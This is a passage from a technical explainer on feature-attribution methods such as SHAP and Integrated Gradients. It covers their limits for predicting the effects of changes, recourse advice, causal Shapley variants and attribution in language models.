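The result holds at every input, not only near peaks like the one in the parabola, but it needs two assumptions. Some of the background, even if only a single training row, must lie outside the interval in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. The class of possible models must also be able to combine any behaviour near the input with straight lines elsewhere, as large enough ReLU networks can. The proof covers continuous features and, for SHAP, the marginal value function. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional value function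 but did not prove it.

They also argue that the gradient reliably detects whether an output responds to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail in neighbourhoods of any size. The proposition about gradients states that one size works for all models, but the proof only shows that each model has a size that works. No single size works for every smooth model, because a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just before the edge of the neighbourhood.

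### Wrong signs in a small class of models

The theorem is about the worst model in a rich class. Bilodeau and colleagues also study how often attributions mislead for a random model from a very small class, the functions $a x^n - x$ with $n$ fixed and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the input $x = 1$ with a background whose average of $x^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1. According to their proposition, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2.

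When $n = 2$ and the background has mean 0 and variance 0.8, the attribution is $0.2a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ exceeds 5. The slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 1/2. The attribution and the slope therefore have opposite signs when $a$ is between 1/2 and 5, which happens in 31% of draws. For example, when $a = 1$, the attribution is −0.8 and the slope is +1.

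The proof assumes a mean of 0, which the proposition does not list among its conditions, and the result fails without it. With a single baseline at 0.9, the average of $x^2$ is 0.81, which is within the stated range, yet the signs disagree for only about 1% of draws. This happens because the difference between the outputs at two nearby points gives a good deal of information about the slope between them. The figure of one quarter therefore applies to baselines centred on 0, and an attribution becomes a better guide to small changes as the baseline moves closer to the input.

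### Experiments on trained networks

In the 2022 paper that presents the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because networks trained in practice might avoid the awkward cases. They used five tables of data (on wines, credit approvals, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three sets of small images. For each data set they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test inputs. Every pixel in an image counts as a feature, and they tested a sample of ten pixels.

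To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the model on 20 of these changes. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average after the increases. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it does for 80% of comparable inputs. They then used the attributions to predict these results. They predicted an increase if the attribution was above a threshold, and a response to a spurious feature if the attribution's absolute value was above a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds for each task and plotted correct detections against false alarms.

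SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs; and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. A single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, so the image results are weak evidence about SHAP in particular.

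The recourse rule itself explains part of the failure on the tables. In a linear model, an attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its baseline, so its sign matches the slope only if the feature is above the baseline. In the rent model, distance got +50 because the flat was 2 kilometres out and the baseline flat was 3, although every extra kilometre lowers the rent. With the mean as the baseline, roughly half of all feature values lie below it, so the rule would be wrong about half the time even for a linear model. With each feature's minimum as the baseline, no value lies below it, which fits Bilodeau and colleagues' observation that Integrated Gradients generally did better with the minimum than with the mean.

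Dividing each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline would have been a fairer test, and it recovers the slopes of a linear model exactly. But people do use the sign of the raw attribution, and the theorem also applies to the divided version.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran a more recent test in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They split the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into thousands of features. They trained a classifier to recognise positive film reviews from these features and explained the classifier with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Then they strengthened 116 of the features one at a time inside the language model and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

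| Explanation, averaged over sentences | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Coefficients of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The attributions only weakly predicted how much a feature mattered, and none of their correlations with the direction of its effect differed reliably from zero. The plain coefficients predicted direction far better. For the linear classifier, this is expected because a feature's average SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its average in the explained sentences and its average in the background. Both sets of sentences come from the same data, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. Attributions for single sentences did slightly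 better, and their average correlations with direction were about 0.1. The comparison is also indirect because the attributions explain the classifier while the intervention changes the language model, and the two may use the features differently.

### Complete attributions move with the input

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already found a conflict between completeness and local behaviour. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. A small change therefore has the same effect everywhere within a region, so they ask that an explanation also stay the same within a region, a property they call weak dependence on the input.

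Their example has a baseline of $(0,0)$. The model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ if both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Integrated Gradients, $x_1$ | Integrated Gradients, $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where raising $x_1$ increases the prediction three times as much as raising $x_2$ by the same amount. Yet $x_2$ has the larger attribution in the first row, the two are equal in the second, and $x_1$ has the larger attribution in the third. This happens because the straight line from the baseline to each input first crosses the region where $x_2$ matters more, and the attributions include the contribution from that part of the line.

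In the sense of completeness used so far, the conflict takes one step to prove. If the input moves within a region and the output changes, the sum of the attributions has to change, so the attributions can't all stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret prove something broader. They call an explanation complete if one can work out the output from the explanation and the input by any formula, not only by adding up. A linear formula in $D$ features has $D$ coefficients and a constant, which makes $D + 1$ numbers, and an explanation has only $D$. Different formulas must therefore share an explanation, and nobody can recover the output from it. (The count assumes that explanations vary smoothly with the model, because otherwise one could hide two numbers in the digits of one.)

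This broader result does not apply to linear models, because the coefficients alone determine the difference between any two outputs. It also does not apply to ReLU networks without constants. For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose attributing part of the output to the constants inside the network. This satisfies both properties but requires a number for every constant as well as every input feature.

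Their theorem shows that two desirable properties cannot coexist. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues instead starts from methods that have both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and shows what users cannot infer from these methods. People sometimes misreport it as showing that desirable properties conflict. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

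### Advice for rejected applicants

The difference between a feature's attribution and the effect of changing that feature matters most to people who want a different decision. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe a lending model that approves only applicants who are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000. In their data, 40 of 160 people meet both conditions, so the average output is 0.25. For an applicant over 60 with less than 60,000 in savings, knowing either feature brings the expected output down to 0, so the Shapley values of age and savings are −0.125 each. A notice based on these values would list savings as a reason for the rejection, but saving more would not help, because the model rejects everyone over 60.

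Cheon and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained on real credit data. For one rejected applicant, the four features with the largest SHAP values included age, which nobody can change, and credit utilisation, which could not have led to approval through any possible change on its own. Changing either monthly income or the number of credit lines alone could have reversed the decision, though neither was in the top four. Cheon and colleagues suggest ranking features by the share of feasible changes to each feature alone that lead to approval.

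Some of the difficulty remains for any method that gives one number per feature, complete or not. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) describe software that rejects a profile picture if there is too little contrast between the person and the background. Let $x$ be the background's brightness minus the person's, and let the score be $x^2$. Suppose the user can change $x$ by at most 1 and needs the score to rise by at least 1. If $x$ is above 0, only a lighter background is enough, and if $x$ is below 0, only a darker one is. A useful attribution must therefore be positive when $x$ is above 0 and negative when $x$ is below 0. If it also changes gradually, so that nearly identical pictures get similar attributions, it must be zero at $x = 0$, where either a lighter or a darker background would work. Fokkema and colleagues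 suggest giving several attributions in such cases.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Bilodeau and colleagues assume only that the model belongs to a rich class, but a user often knows more about it. If a lender has constrained its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, the falling curves in the table are impossible and the proof no longer works. In that case, though, the applicant already knows from the constraint which way to change their income, so the attribution adds little.

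*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) shows formally that how informative an explanation is depends on what is already known about the model. It considers all the models that could have produced a given prediction, and calls an explanation informative if the models that also have that explanation form a less complex set. Complexity here means how well the models in a set can fit random labels. SHAP is informative for sufficiently shallow decision trees, but not if the tree could have any depth. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small, but not if the model could be any differentiable function. The paper concludes that developers should vouch for a model's simplicity, or for an explanation's validity in a whole region around the input, and that explanations are otherwise "meaningless".

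SHAP and Integrated Gradients were built to explain why an output differs from a reference value, not how it would change if a feature changed. For the parabola, the attribution of +2 correctly accounts for the difference between the output of 2 and the average of 0. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, rejects the plain gradient partly because it gives zero to a feature whose effect has levelled off, as in the earlier example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$. Integrated Gradients is designed to give such a feature credit for the rise before that point.

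Because of completeness, the sum of the attributions does predict the effect of returning all features to their baseline values together. An individual attribution doesn't necessarily predict the effect of returning that feature alone. In the spending example, returning only the quantity to its baseline changes the output by more than the quantity's attribution. Kumar and colleagues add that choosing a desirable outcome as the baseline does not solve this, because the effect of changing one feature alone is only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages.

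Users may confuse these questions. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents and still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. To find out how a change would affect the prediction, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input over inferring the answer from attributions.

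## Are additive attributions evidence about causes in the world?

Running the model on a changed input shows how the prediction would change, but not whether making that change in the world would help the person the prediction is about. A model can predict an outcome accurately from features that do not cause it, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign attributions to those features as they do to any others.

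### Three questions about one patient

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have an infection, $Z$, that nobody tests for, and it keeps them in hospital for 10 extra days. Everyone with the infection gets a rash, and nobody else does. Let $X$ be 1 for patients with a rash and 0 for the others. The model $f = 10X$ predicts the extra days correctly for every patient, and its average output is 5. For a patient with a rash, it predicts 10 and the rash gets an attribution of +5, so the average and the attribution add up exactly to the prediction.

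People may want to know three things about this prediction:

- which inputs made the model output this number;
- what the model would output if the patient's circumstances changed and other features changed with them;
- what would happen to the real outcome.

We can answer the question about the inputs with SHAP, because the rash accounts for the 5 days above the average. The answers to the other questions depend on what the doctor does.

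| Treatment | Change in the prediction | Change in days in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cream that clears the rash | −10 | 0 |
| Antibiotic that cures the infection | −10 | −10 |

A doctor who read the +5 as the effect of the rash would prescribe the cream.

A change in someone's circumstances can also alter several inputs, so its effect on the model's output can differ from the effect of changing one input and running the model again. Suppose an insurer charges 100 euros more in the city and 1 euro for every 100 kilometres driven in a year. A customer who moves to the country saves 100 euros if nothing else changes. If the new commute adds 15,000 kilometres, the premium rises by 50 euros instead. The premium formula doesn't show whether the outcome changes, for example whether the customer has more accidents after moving.

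### Why an exact sum is not causal evidence

SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output, and both are facts about the model. The values assigned to subsets of the features can be estimated from observed data, taken from an intervention or made up without changing that total.

In the lender's example, the model ignores group membership. An applicant from group A who lives in the north scores 600, which is 50 points above the average of 550. The split of those 50 points among the features depends on the score we expect when we know only the group.

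| Expected score when only the group is known | Share of group | Share of region |
|---|---|---|
| 580, the average score in group A | 15 | 35 |
| 550, the average if joining group A moves nobody to the north | 0 | 50 |
| 0, an invented number | −275 | 325 |

Every row sums to exactly 50.

More data would not show which row describes the effect of group membership. *Causal Shapley Values* describes four causal structures that produce identical data for two features. Obesity and sleep apnoea, for example, might share a genetic cause, or each might make the other worse. Determining which is true requires information from another source.

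### Adding causal knowledge to the model's explanation

Several methods let the user supply causal knowledge, usually as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

| Method | What it explains | What the user must supply | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | The model's output | Some known causes and their effects | Symmetry |
| Causal Shapley values | The model's output | A causal order of the features, and which of them share hidden causes | None |
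| do-Shapley values | The real outcome | A causal graph from which one can calculate the effects | None |
| cc-Shapley values | The real outcome | A causal graph, and data or equations for simulating it | Completeness |

Asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If membership in group A affects where people live, group membership always comes before region. Group membership then gets 580 − 550 = 30, and region gets the remaining 20.

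*Asymmetric Shapley values* applies this to a model that predicts from census data who earns more than $50,000. The only causal knowledge it uses is that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex has a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help to predict income. Sex accounts for about 3% of the model's accuracy, which is a lot because the model is right 85% of the time and always guessing the more common answer would be right 76% of the time.

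Causal Shapley values keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the features in $S$ to these values and everything they affect responds, while anything merely correlated with them stays the same. The shares in the lender's example then depend on why group A lives in the north more often.

| Reason | Asymmetric: group, region | Causal: group, region |
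|---|---|---|
| Membership affects where people live | 30, 20 | 15, 35 |
| Where people live affects membership | 0, 50 | 0, 50 |
| Both depend on where a person's parents lived | 15, 35 | 0, 50 |

In the last row, neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric method has no causal order to apply and gives the ordinary conditional shares. It credits membership even though changing a person's membership would not affect them. The causal version correctly gives membership no credit.

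The causal version of SHAP that Heskes and colleagues developed also separates direct from indirect effects. In the first row, the group's 15 points are entirely indirect, because they reach the score through the region, and the region's 35 are entirely direct. Marginal SHAP can only show direct effects. Heskes and colleagues object that it explains a bicycle rental forecast the same way for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although 13 degrees is warm for winter. Janzing and colleagues would reply that this is correct for a question about the model's inputs.

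When membership does affect where people live, the two methods disagree, and Heskes and colleagues leave the choice to the context. Some research suggests that people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events, which favours 30 and 20. But without symmetry, adding a causal arrow that has no effect can change the shares. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is on, and all combinations are equally common. For an output of 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the user declares that $x_1$ comes before $x_2$, with a causal effect of zero, the asymmetric shares become 0 and 1/2, although the data and the model are unchanged.

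*shapr* (2025) describes a software package for both methods. For either one, the user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. The causal version also requires the user to declare, for each group, whether a hidden common cause links its members. In the lender's example, with region and membership in one group, that declaration determines whether membership gets 0 or 15.

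Both methods still explain the model. For the patient with the rash, both attribute +5 to $X$, because setting $X$ to 1 changes the prediction whether or not it affects the infection.

### Explaining the outcome itself

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, introduced do-Shapley values, which replace the model's output with the real outcome $Y$:

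$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Giving a random patient a rash leaves the expected stay at 5 extra days, so $v$ is 5 with or without the rash, and the rash gets an attribution of 0. Completeness still holds, but the attributions now sum to the effect of setting all the listed features, which is 5 − 5 = 0. They no longer account for the prediction, so an auditor can't use them to explain a score.

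*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) treats "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value. The two can differ, since the rash's value is +5 under one and 0 under the other. They agree if, whatever values someone sets the features to, the model's output equals the expected outcome.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate their method with salaries that depend on age, education and seniority. A simpler version leaves out seniority. Salaries are 30,000 euros, plus 20,000 for staff over 45 and 10,000 for staff with a degree. Half the staff are over 45, and 80% of them have a degree, compared with 20% of the younger half. We assume that age causes this difference. The average salary is 45,000 euros.

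Staff with a degree earn 56,000 on average, but that is partly because most of them are over 45. To find the effect of a degree, we average the salaries of degree holders in each age group and weight the two averages by each group's share of the whole staff, because granting someone a degree doesn't make them older. This gives 50,000. The table shows, in thousands of euros, how three versions explain an older degree holder's salary of 60,000.

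| Version | $v$ with only age known | $v$ with only degree known | Share of age | Share of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 55 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Conditional | 58 | 56 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| do-Shapley | 58 | 50 | 11.5 | 3.5 |

All three versions sum to 15. The conditional version gives the degree nearly twice as much as the do-Shapley version does, because it attributes some of the effect of age to the degree.

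The calculation was impractical until recently, because $d$ features can require up to $2^d$ interventions, and each could need its own formula, like the one for the degree, and its own trained models. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal graph and simulate every intervention in it. Their method assumes that the graph is right, that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, and that the effects are identifiable, meaning the graph and the data together determine them. The graph may include hidden common causes as long as the effects stay identifiable.

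Witter and colleagues reduce the work further by using the graph to find sets of features that have the same effect when set. If season affects bicycle rentals only through temperature, for example, setting both has the same effect as setting temperature alone, so one calculation covers both cases. They then compute exact values from the distinct cases, which number between $d$ and $2^d$ depending on the graph. They also prove that if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable, all the other effects are too, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of about a million. But none of this tests whether the graph is right, and shares computed from a wrong graph add up just as exactly.

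A do-Shapley value also averages over everything the data does not record. If a drug adds two years of life for half of patients and takes away two years from the other half, and the data does not distinguish the two groups, the drug's average effect is 0. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) instead addresses a single case, holding its unrecorded circumstances fixed, which requires knowing more about the mechanism.

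*CAS* (2026) divides the expected effect of taking a list of actions together among the actions. It then converts the shares to percentages of their total absolute size, which loses information. For example, two actions with shares of +10 and −10 each get 50%, although the expected effect of taking both is zero.

### When the outcome causes the features

Diagnosis infers causes from effects, and do-Shapley values are of little use for this. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a diabetes blood test taken after breakfast. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise.

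At a reading of 125, a patient who ate 10 grams has about a 99% chance of having diabetes, and one who ate 60 grams has about a 3% chance. A big breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes becomes a less likely explanation. Conditional and causal Shapley values therefore both show diabetes as less likely after a larger breakfast. This correctly describes a good diagnostic model, though Martin and Haufe call it false. It would be false to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

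Do-Shapley values give 0 to both features, because neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes. This is correct but doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why the test points to diabetes. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values give credit to the glucose reading and 0 to breakfast. For each feature, the method uses the observed value but treats the other features as if someone had set them. As a result, the shares generally don't sum to a fixed total.

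In a second simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and diabetes raises two blood sugar measurements. A high body mass index appeared to go with a lower risk under ordinary Shapley values and with a higher risk under cc-Shapley values. But a cc-Shapley value isn't the effect of changing a feature either. When there is only one feature, the method has no others to set, so the patient's rash still gets +5.

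### When a predictive model does point to causes

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, changing an input changes the model's output on average if and only if that feature directly causes the outcome. The data must record all the relevant variables, and no feature can be an effect of the outcome. The model must match the probabilities in the data exactly, and every independence in the data must come from the causal structure, not from effects that cancel out.

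The rash model breaks the condition about recorded variables because nobody tests for the infection. When a hidden cause has a recorded stand-in, Cheng and colleagues count the stand-in as a suitable substitute, so by their standard the model's reliance on the rash is a correct finding. This standard suits a domain expert judging whether a model relies on sensible information, but it would not stop the doctor from prescribing the cream.

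In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP package's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate customers' subscription renewals, so they know the true effect of every feature. They then train an ordinary predictive model and compare its SHAP values with those effects.

| Feature | What SHAP shows | True effect on renewal |
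|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Advertising aimed at the customer | Positive | None |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive |

Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more often. Salespeople give the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. Nobody records how much a customer needs the product, so the model uses bug reports and discounts as proxies for it. The model forecasts revenue well, but a manager who read its attributions as causal effects would wrongly conclude that adding bugs and cutting discounts would raise revenue. SHAP's attribution for the economy does reflect a causal effect, because the economy is unrelated to the other features and to unmeasured factors. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is rare unless the data comes partly from experiments.

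### How researchers have read SHAP

Some researchers read attributions as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 700 business papers that cite SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data, such as which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. One author recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

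Ragodos and colleagues tested whether SHAP values recover features' effects, using simulated data in which each feature had a known linear effect. Even with independent features and an accurate model, SHAP often got the direction of an effect wrong, and it did worse as the number of features grew. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average helped, but did not remove the problem. The test was also lenient, since SHAP only had to recover statistical relationships, which need not be causal.

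Some medical papers interpret attributions in a similar way, though individual cases do not show how common this is. *Predicting the risk of hypertension using machine learning algorithms*, a study from Ethiopia, gives completeness as a reason to trust SHAP's results about risk factors more than LIME's. SHAP's values do sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, while LIME's need not, but SHAP's would do so even if the features were symptoms of hypertension rather than causes.

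*SHAP-interpretable machine learning integrating exposures and multi-omics reveals immune alterations and biomarkers* aims to measure the "driving effects" of smoking, pollution and other exposures on patterns of lung disease by explaining a random forest trained on regional data. Smoking does cause lung disease, but we know this from other research. The same calculation would assign importance to anything that happened to be more common in the affected regions.

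*Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits an earlier SHAP analysis with revealing a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and coronary heart disease. A SHAP plot shows how the attribution varies with the recorded exposure, so it can relate the dose to the model's prediction but cannot show the dose's effect on the disease.

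*Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* is more careful. It uses average SHAP values as the "patient-specific causal effect" of hidden disease processes on whether a lung nodule is malignant, but it first separates the records into statistically independent sources, which reduces the overlap that misled the subscription model. It also compares the 20 highest-ranked sources with a reference list of causes. However, a source could be independent of the others and still be a consequence of the cancer.

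Other papers explicitly warn against causal readings. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, about live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a variable's high SHAP importance is not evidence that modifying it would change the chance of a birth. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* also denies that its SHAP ranking is causal, but then matches the modifiable features in that ranking, such as walking speed, to existing treatment recommendations. Like the rash, slow walking may be a symptom, in this case an early sign of cognitive decline. If so, walking faster would not prevent the decline. The ranking adds no evidence for the recommendations, though they may be well supported by other evidence.

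*Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* simulated how exposures over a lifetime lead to disease. SHAP performed well when the pattern was simple, but often picked out the wrong variables when it was complex. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* warns that a high-ranking lifestyle factor may be a proxy for something that nobody can change, in which case preventive advice to change the lifestyle factor would be useless. It adds that research on explaining lifestyle-related cancer risk has not yet addressed this problem systematically.

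### Attributions as hypotheses

Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP attributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of stroke patients, similarly describes its interpretations as generating hypotheses, not confirming any biological mechanism, in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis".

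In the rash example, an attribution of +5 gives doctors a good reason to find out what links the rash to long stays, which could lead them to the infection. A trial that gave the cream to a random half of patients would then show that the rash itself does not lengthen stays.

Some causal hypotheses can be tested without an experiment. In the subscription example, the data includes everything that affects both advertising and renewal. Dillon and colleagues predict advertising and renewal separately from these other features, then check whether the unexplained parts of the two are related. With this technique, called double machine learning, they correctly find no evidence that advertising works (p = 0.85). The technique can't reliably estimate the effect of discounts, because the data doesn't include the customer's need for the product. To learn that effect, the company could offer discounts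 at random.

Attributions are less reliable for ruling causes out. SHAP gave discounts the wrong sign, so a company that tested only the most promising features would never have tried larger discounts. A model that avoids using more features than it needs can also rely on advertising in place of the features that drive renewal, which then get too little credit. A low attribution is therefore a poor reason to drop a hypothesis that has other support.

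Researchers can also estimate an effect first and then divide it up. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, apply the Shapley formula to the estimated effect of a treatment on people with given characteristics. If a vaccine lowers the risk of infection by 12 percentage points for one person and by 8 on average, the shares of age, health and other characteristics sum to the 4-point difference.

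The 12 points have a causal meaning only under three assumptions. Among people with the same characteristics, who gets the vaccine must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Everyone must have some chance of being in either group. And each person's recorded outcome must be the one the treatment they received would produce. A well-run randomised trial is designed to meet these conditions, and the Shapley axioms do not affect whether they hold. Even then, the shares describe which people benefit more from the vaccine, not what would happen if someone's health changed.

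## Does the accounting carry over to language models?

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a fixed text, a logit or a probability is an ordinary model output, so completeness holds as before. But the user still has to decide what counts as a feature and what it means for one to be absent. If the model writes a whole answer, the user also has to decide which number to divide among the features.

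### Tokens, words and video frames

A feature can be a token, a word or a whole passage. This choice changes the Shapley values but not their total. In an example from *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026), the model's vocabulary splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 only if "H", "anoi" and "capital" are all present. With tokens as features, each gets 1/3, so the city gets 2/3. With words as features, the city gets 1/2. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because a word's attribution is the sum of its tokens' attributions.

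Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word as a feature, choosing words because they are the smallest units that mean something to people, and divided the logit of the correct answer's letter among these features. In models that take many frames, a typical frame got a much smaller attribution than a typical word, and they conclude that the models undervalue video. But neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing, and the Shapley value splits credit among near-copies, as it did with the duplicated late-payment flag. The combined share of all the frames is better evidence, and it was also low for five of the six models.

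### What is a missing word?

Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" reverses the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical. Deleting "was" makes it ungrammatical, so the change in the model's output is partly due to the bad grammar. Pollard and Wray replace missing words with blank space. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tests a mask token, a padding token and the average of all the embeddings as replacements. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers the mask token to padding because several language models are trained to fill in masked words. Models trained only to predict the next token usually have no mask token.

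Integrated Gradients has a further problem with text, even though its attributions still sum to the right total. The straight line from the baseline to a word's embedding passes through points between the embeddings of actual words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) points out that the model never trained on these in-between points, so its gradients there may be unreliable.

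*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) addresses this problem with a path through points close to real words. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, finds the words nearest to each point, and shifts those words so that every coordinate moves steadily from baseline to input. The shifted points are near real words but generally do not match them exactly.

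Enguehard objects that ordinary Integrated Gradients also moves every word at once, so the whole sentence may be meaningless halfway along the path. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time and leaves the others intact. This makes the sentences along the path more realistic, but completeness no longer holds for the whole sentence. Each word's attribution equals the change in output when that word alone returns to its baseline, and in the spending example such changes summed to 7 instead of 5.

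### An answer that changes every time

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out how this affects the Shapley axioms. In their experiment, they give GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, a list of symptoms and ask which disease the patient probably has. Each symptom is a feature, and removing one leaves the prompt grammatical, so the problem of missing words hardly arises.

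A written answer is not a number that can be divided among the symptoms in a prompt. One approach is to ask the model for a diagnosis from the full list of symptoms, then score its answer to each shorter list by how similar it is to the first answer. A separate model turns both answers into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The attributions show which symptoms bring the answer closer to the original one, whether or not the original diagnosis was right.

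Suppose the scores are 0.2 with no symptoms, 0.6 with fever, 0.5 with a rash and 1 with both. Fever's SHAP value is 0.45 and the rash's is 0.35, which sum to 0.8 = 1 − 0.2. The score for fever alone enters this calculation twice, with a plus sign in fever's value and a minus sign in the rash's. If the software queries the model again for the second use and gets 0.4 instead of 0.6, the two terms no longer cancel. The rash's value becomes 0.45 and the sum becomes 0.9 instead of 0.8.

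The remedy is to store the answer to each list of symptoms and reuse it, which also reduces the number of model runs. The table compares this method with the others that Naudot and colleagues analyse and gives the number of runs for ten symptoms.

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer each time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, stored answers | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
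| Shapley values within a sliding window of three symptoms | no | no | yes | at most 64, if stored |
| Removing one symptom at a time | no | yes | yes | 11 |

The sliding window method computes Shapley values for three neighbouring symptoms while all the others stay in the prompt, then moves along by one. Naudot and colleagues' counterexample for this method contains an arithmetic error. They print attributions of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 for a total of 2, but their algorithm gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. Their conclusion still holds, since the corrected values sum to 3.25 rather than 2 and two interchangeable features get different amounts.

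The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy are weaker guarantees than they seem. Dummy guarantees a share of zero only if the observed score is the same with and without the symptom for every list. Two random answers rarely score exactly the same, so a symptom that the model ignores will usually get some credit or blame by chance. Storing the answers does not prevent this, because each stored answer is still random. A second run with new answers would give different shares that also add up. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is.

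They also say that averaging several answers per list reduces the noise but does not restore completeness. That is true if the software draws new answers each time a list comes up. Storing the averages reduces the noise and restores completeness, but it requires more runs.

### Neurons as features

Researchers also want to know which parts of a network produce an output. The simplest parts are neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes. Lundstrom and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to neurons in the same 2022 study that repaired the theorem about path methods. The most direct version is conductance. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, each neuron's value $y$ changes too, and each step credits the neuron with the output's slope in $y$ times the amount by which $y$ has just changed:

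$$\mathrm{Cond}_y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

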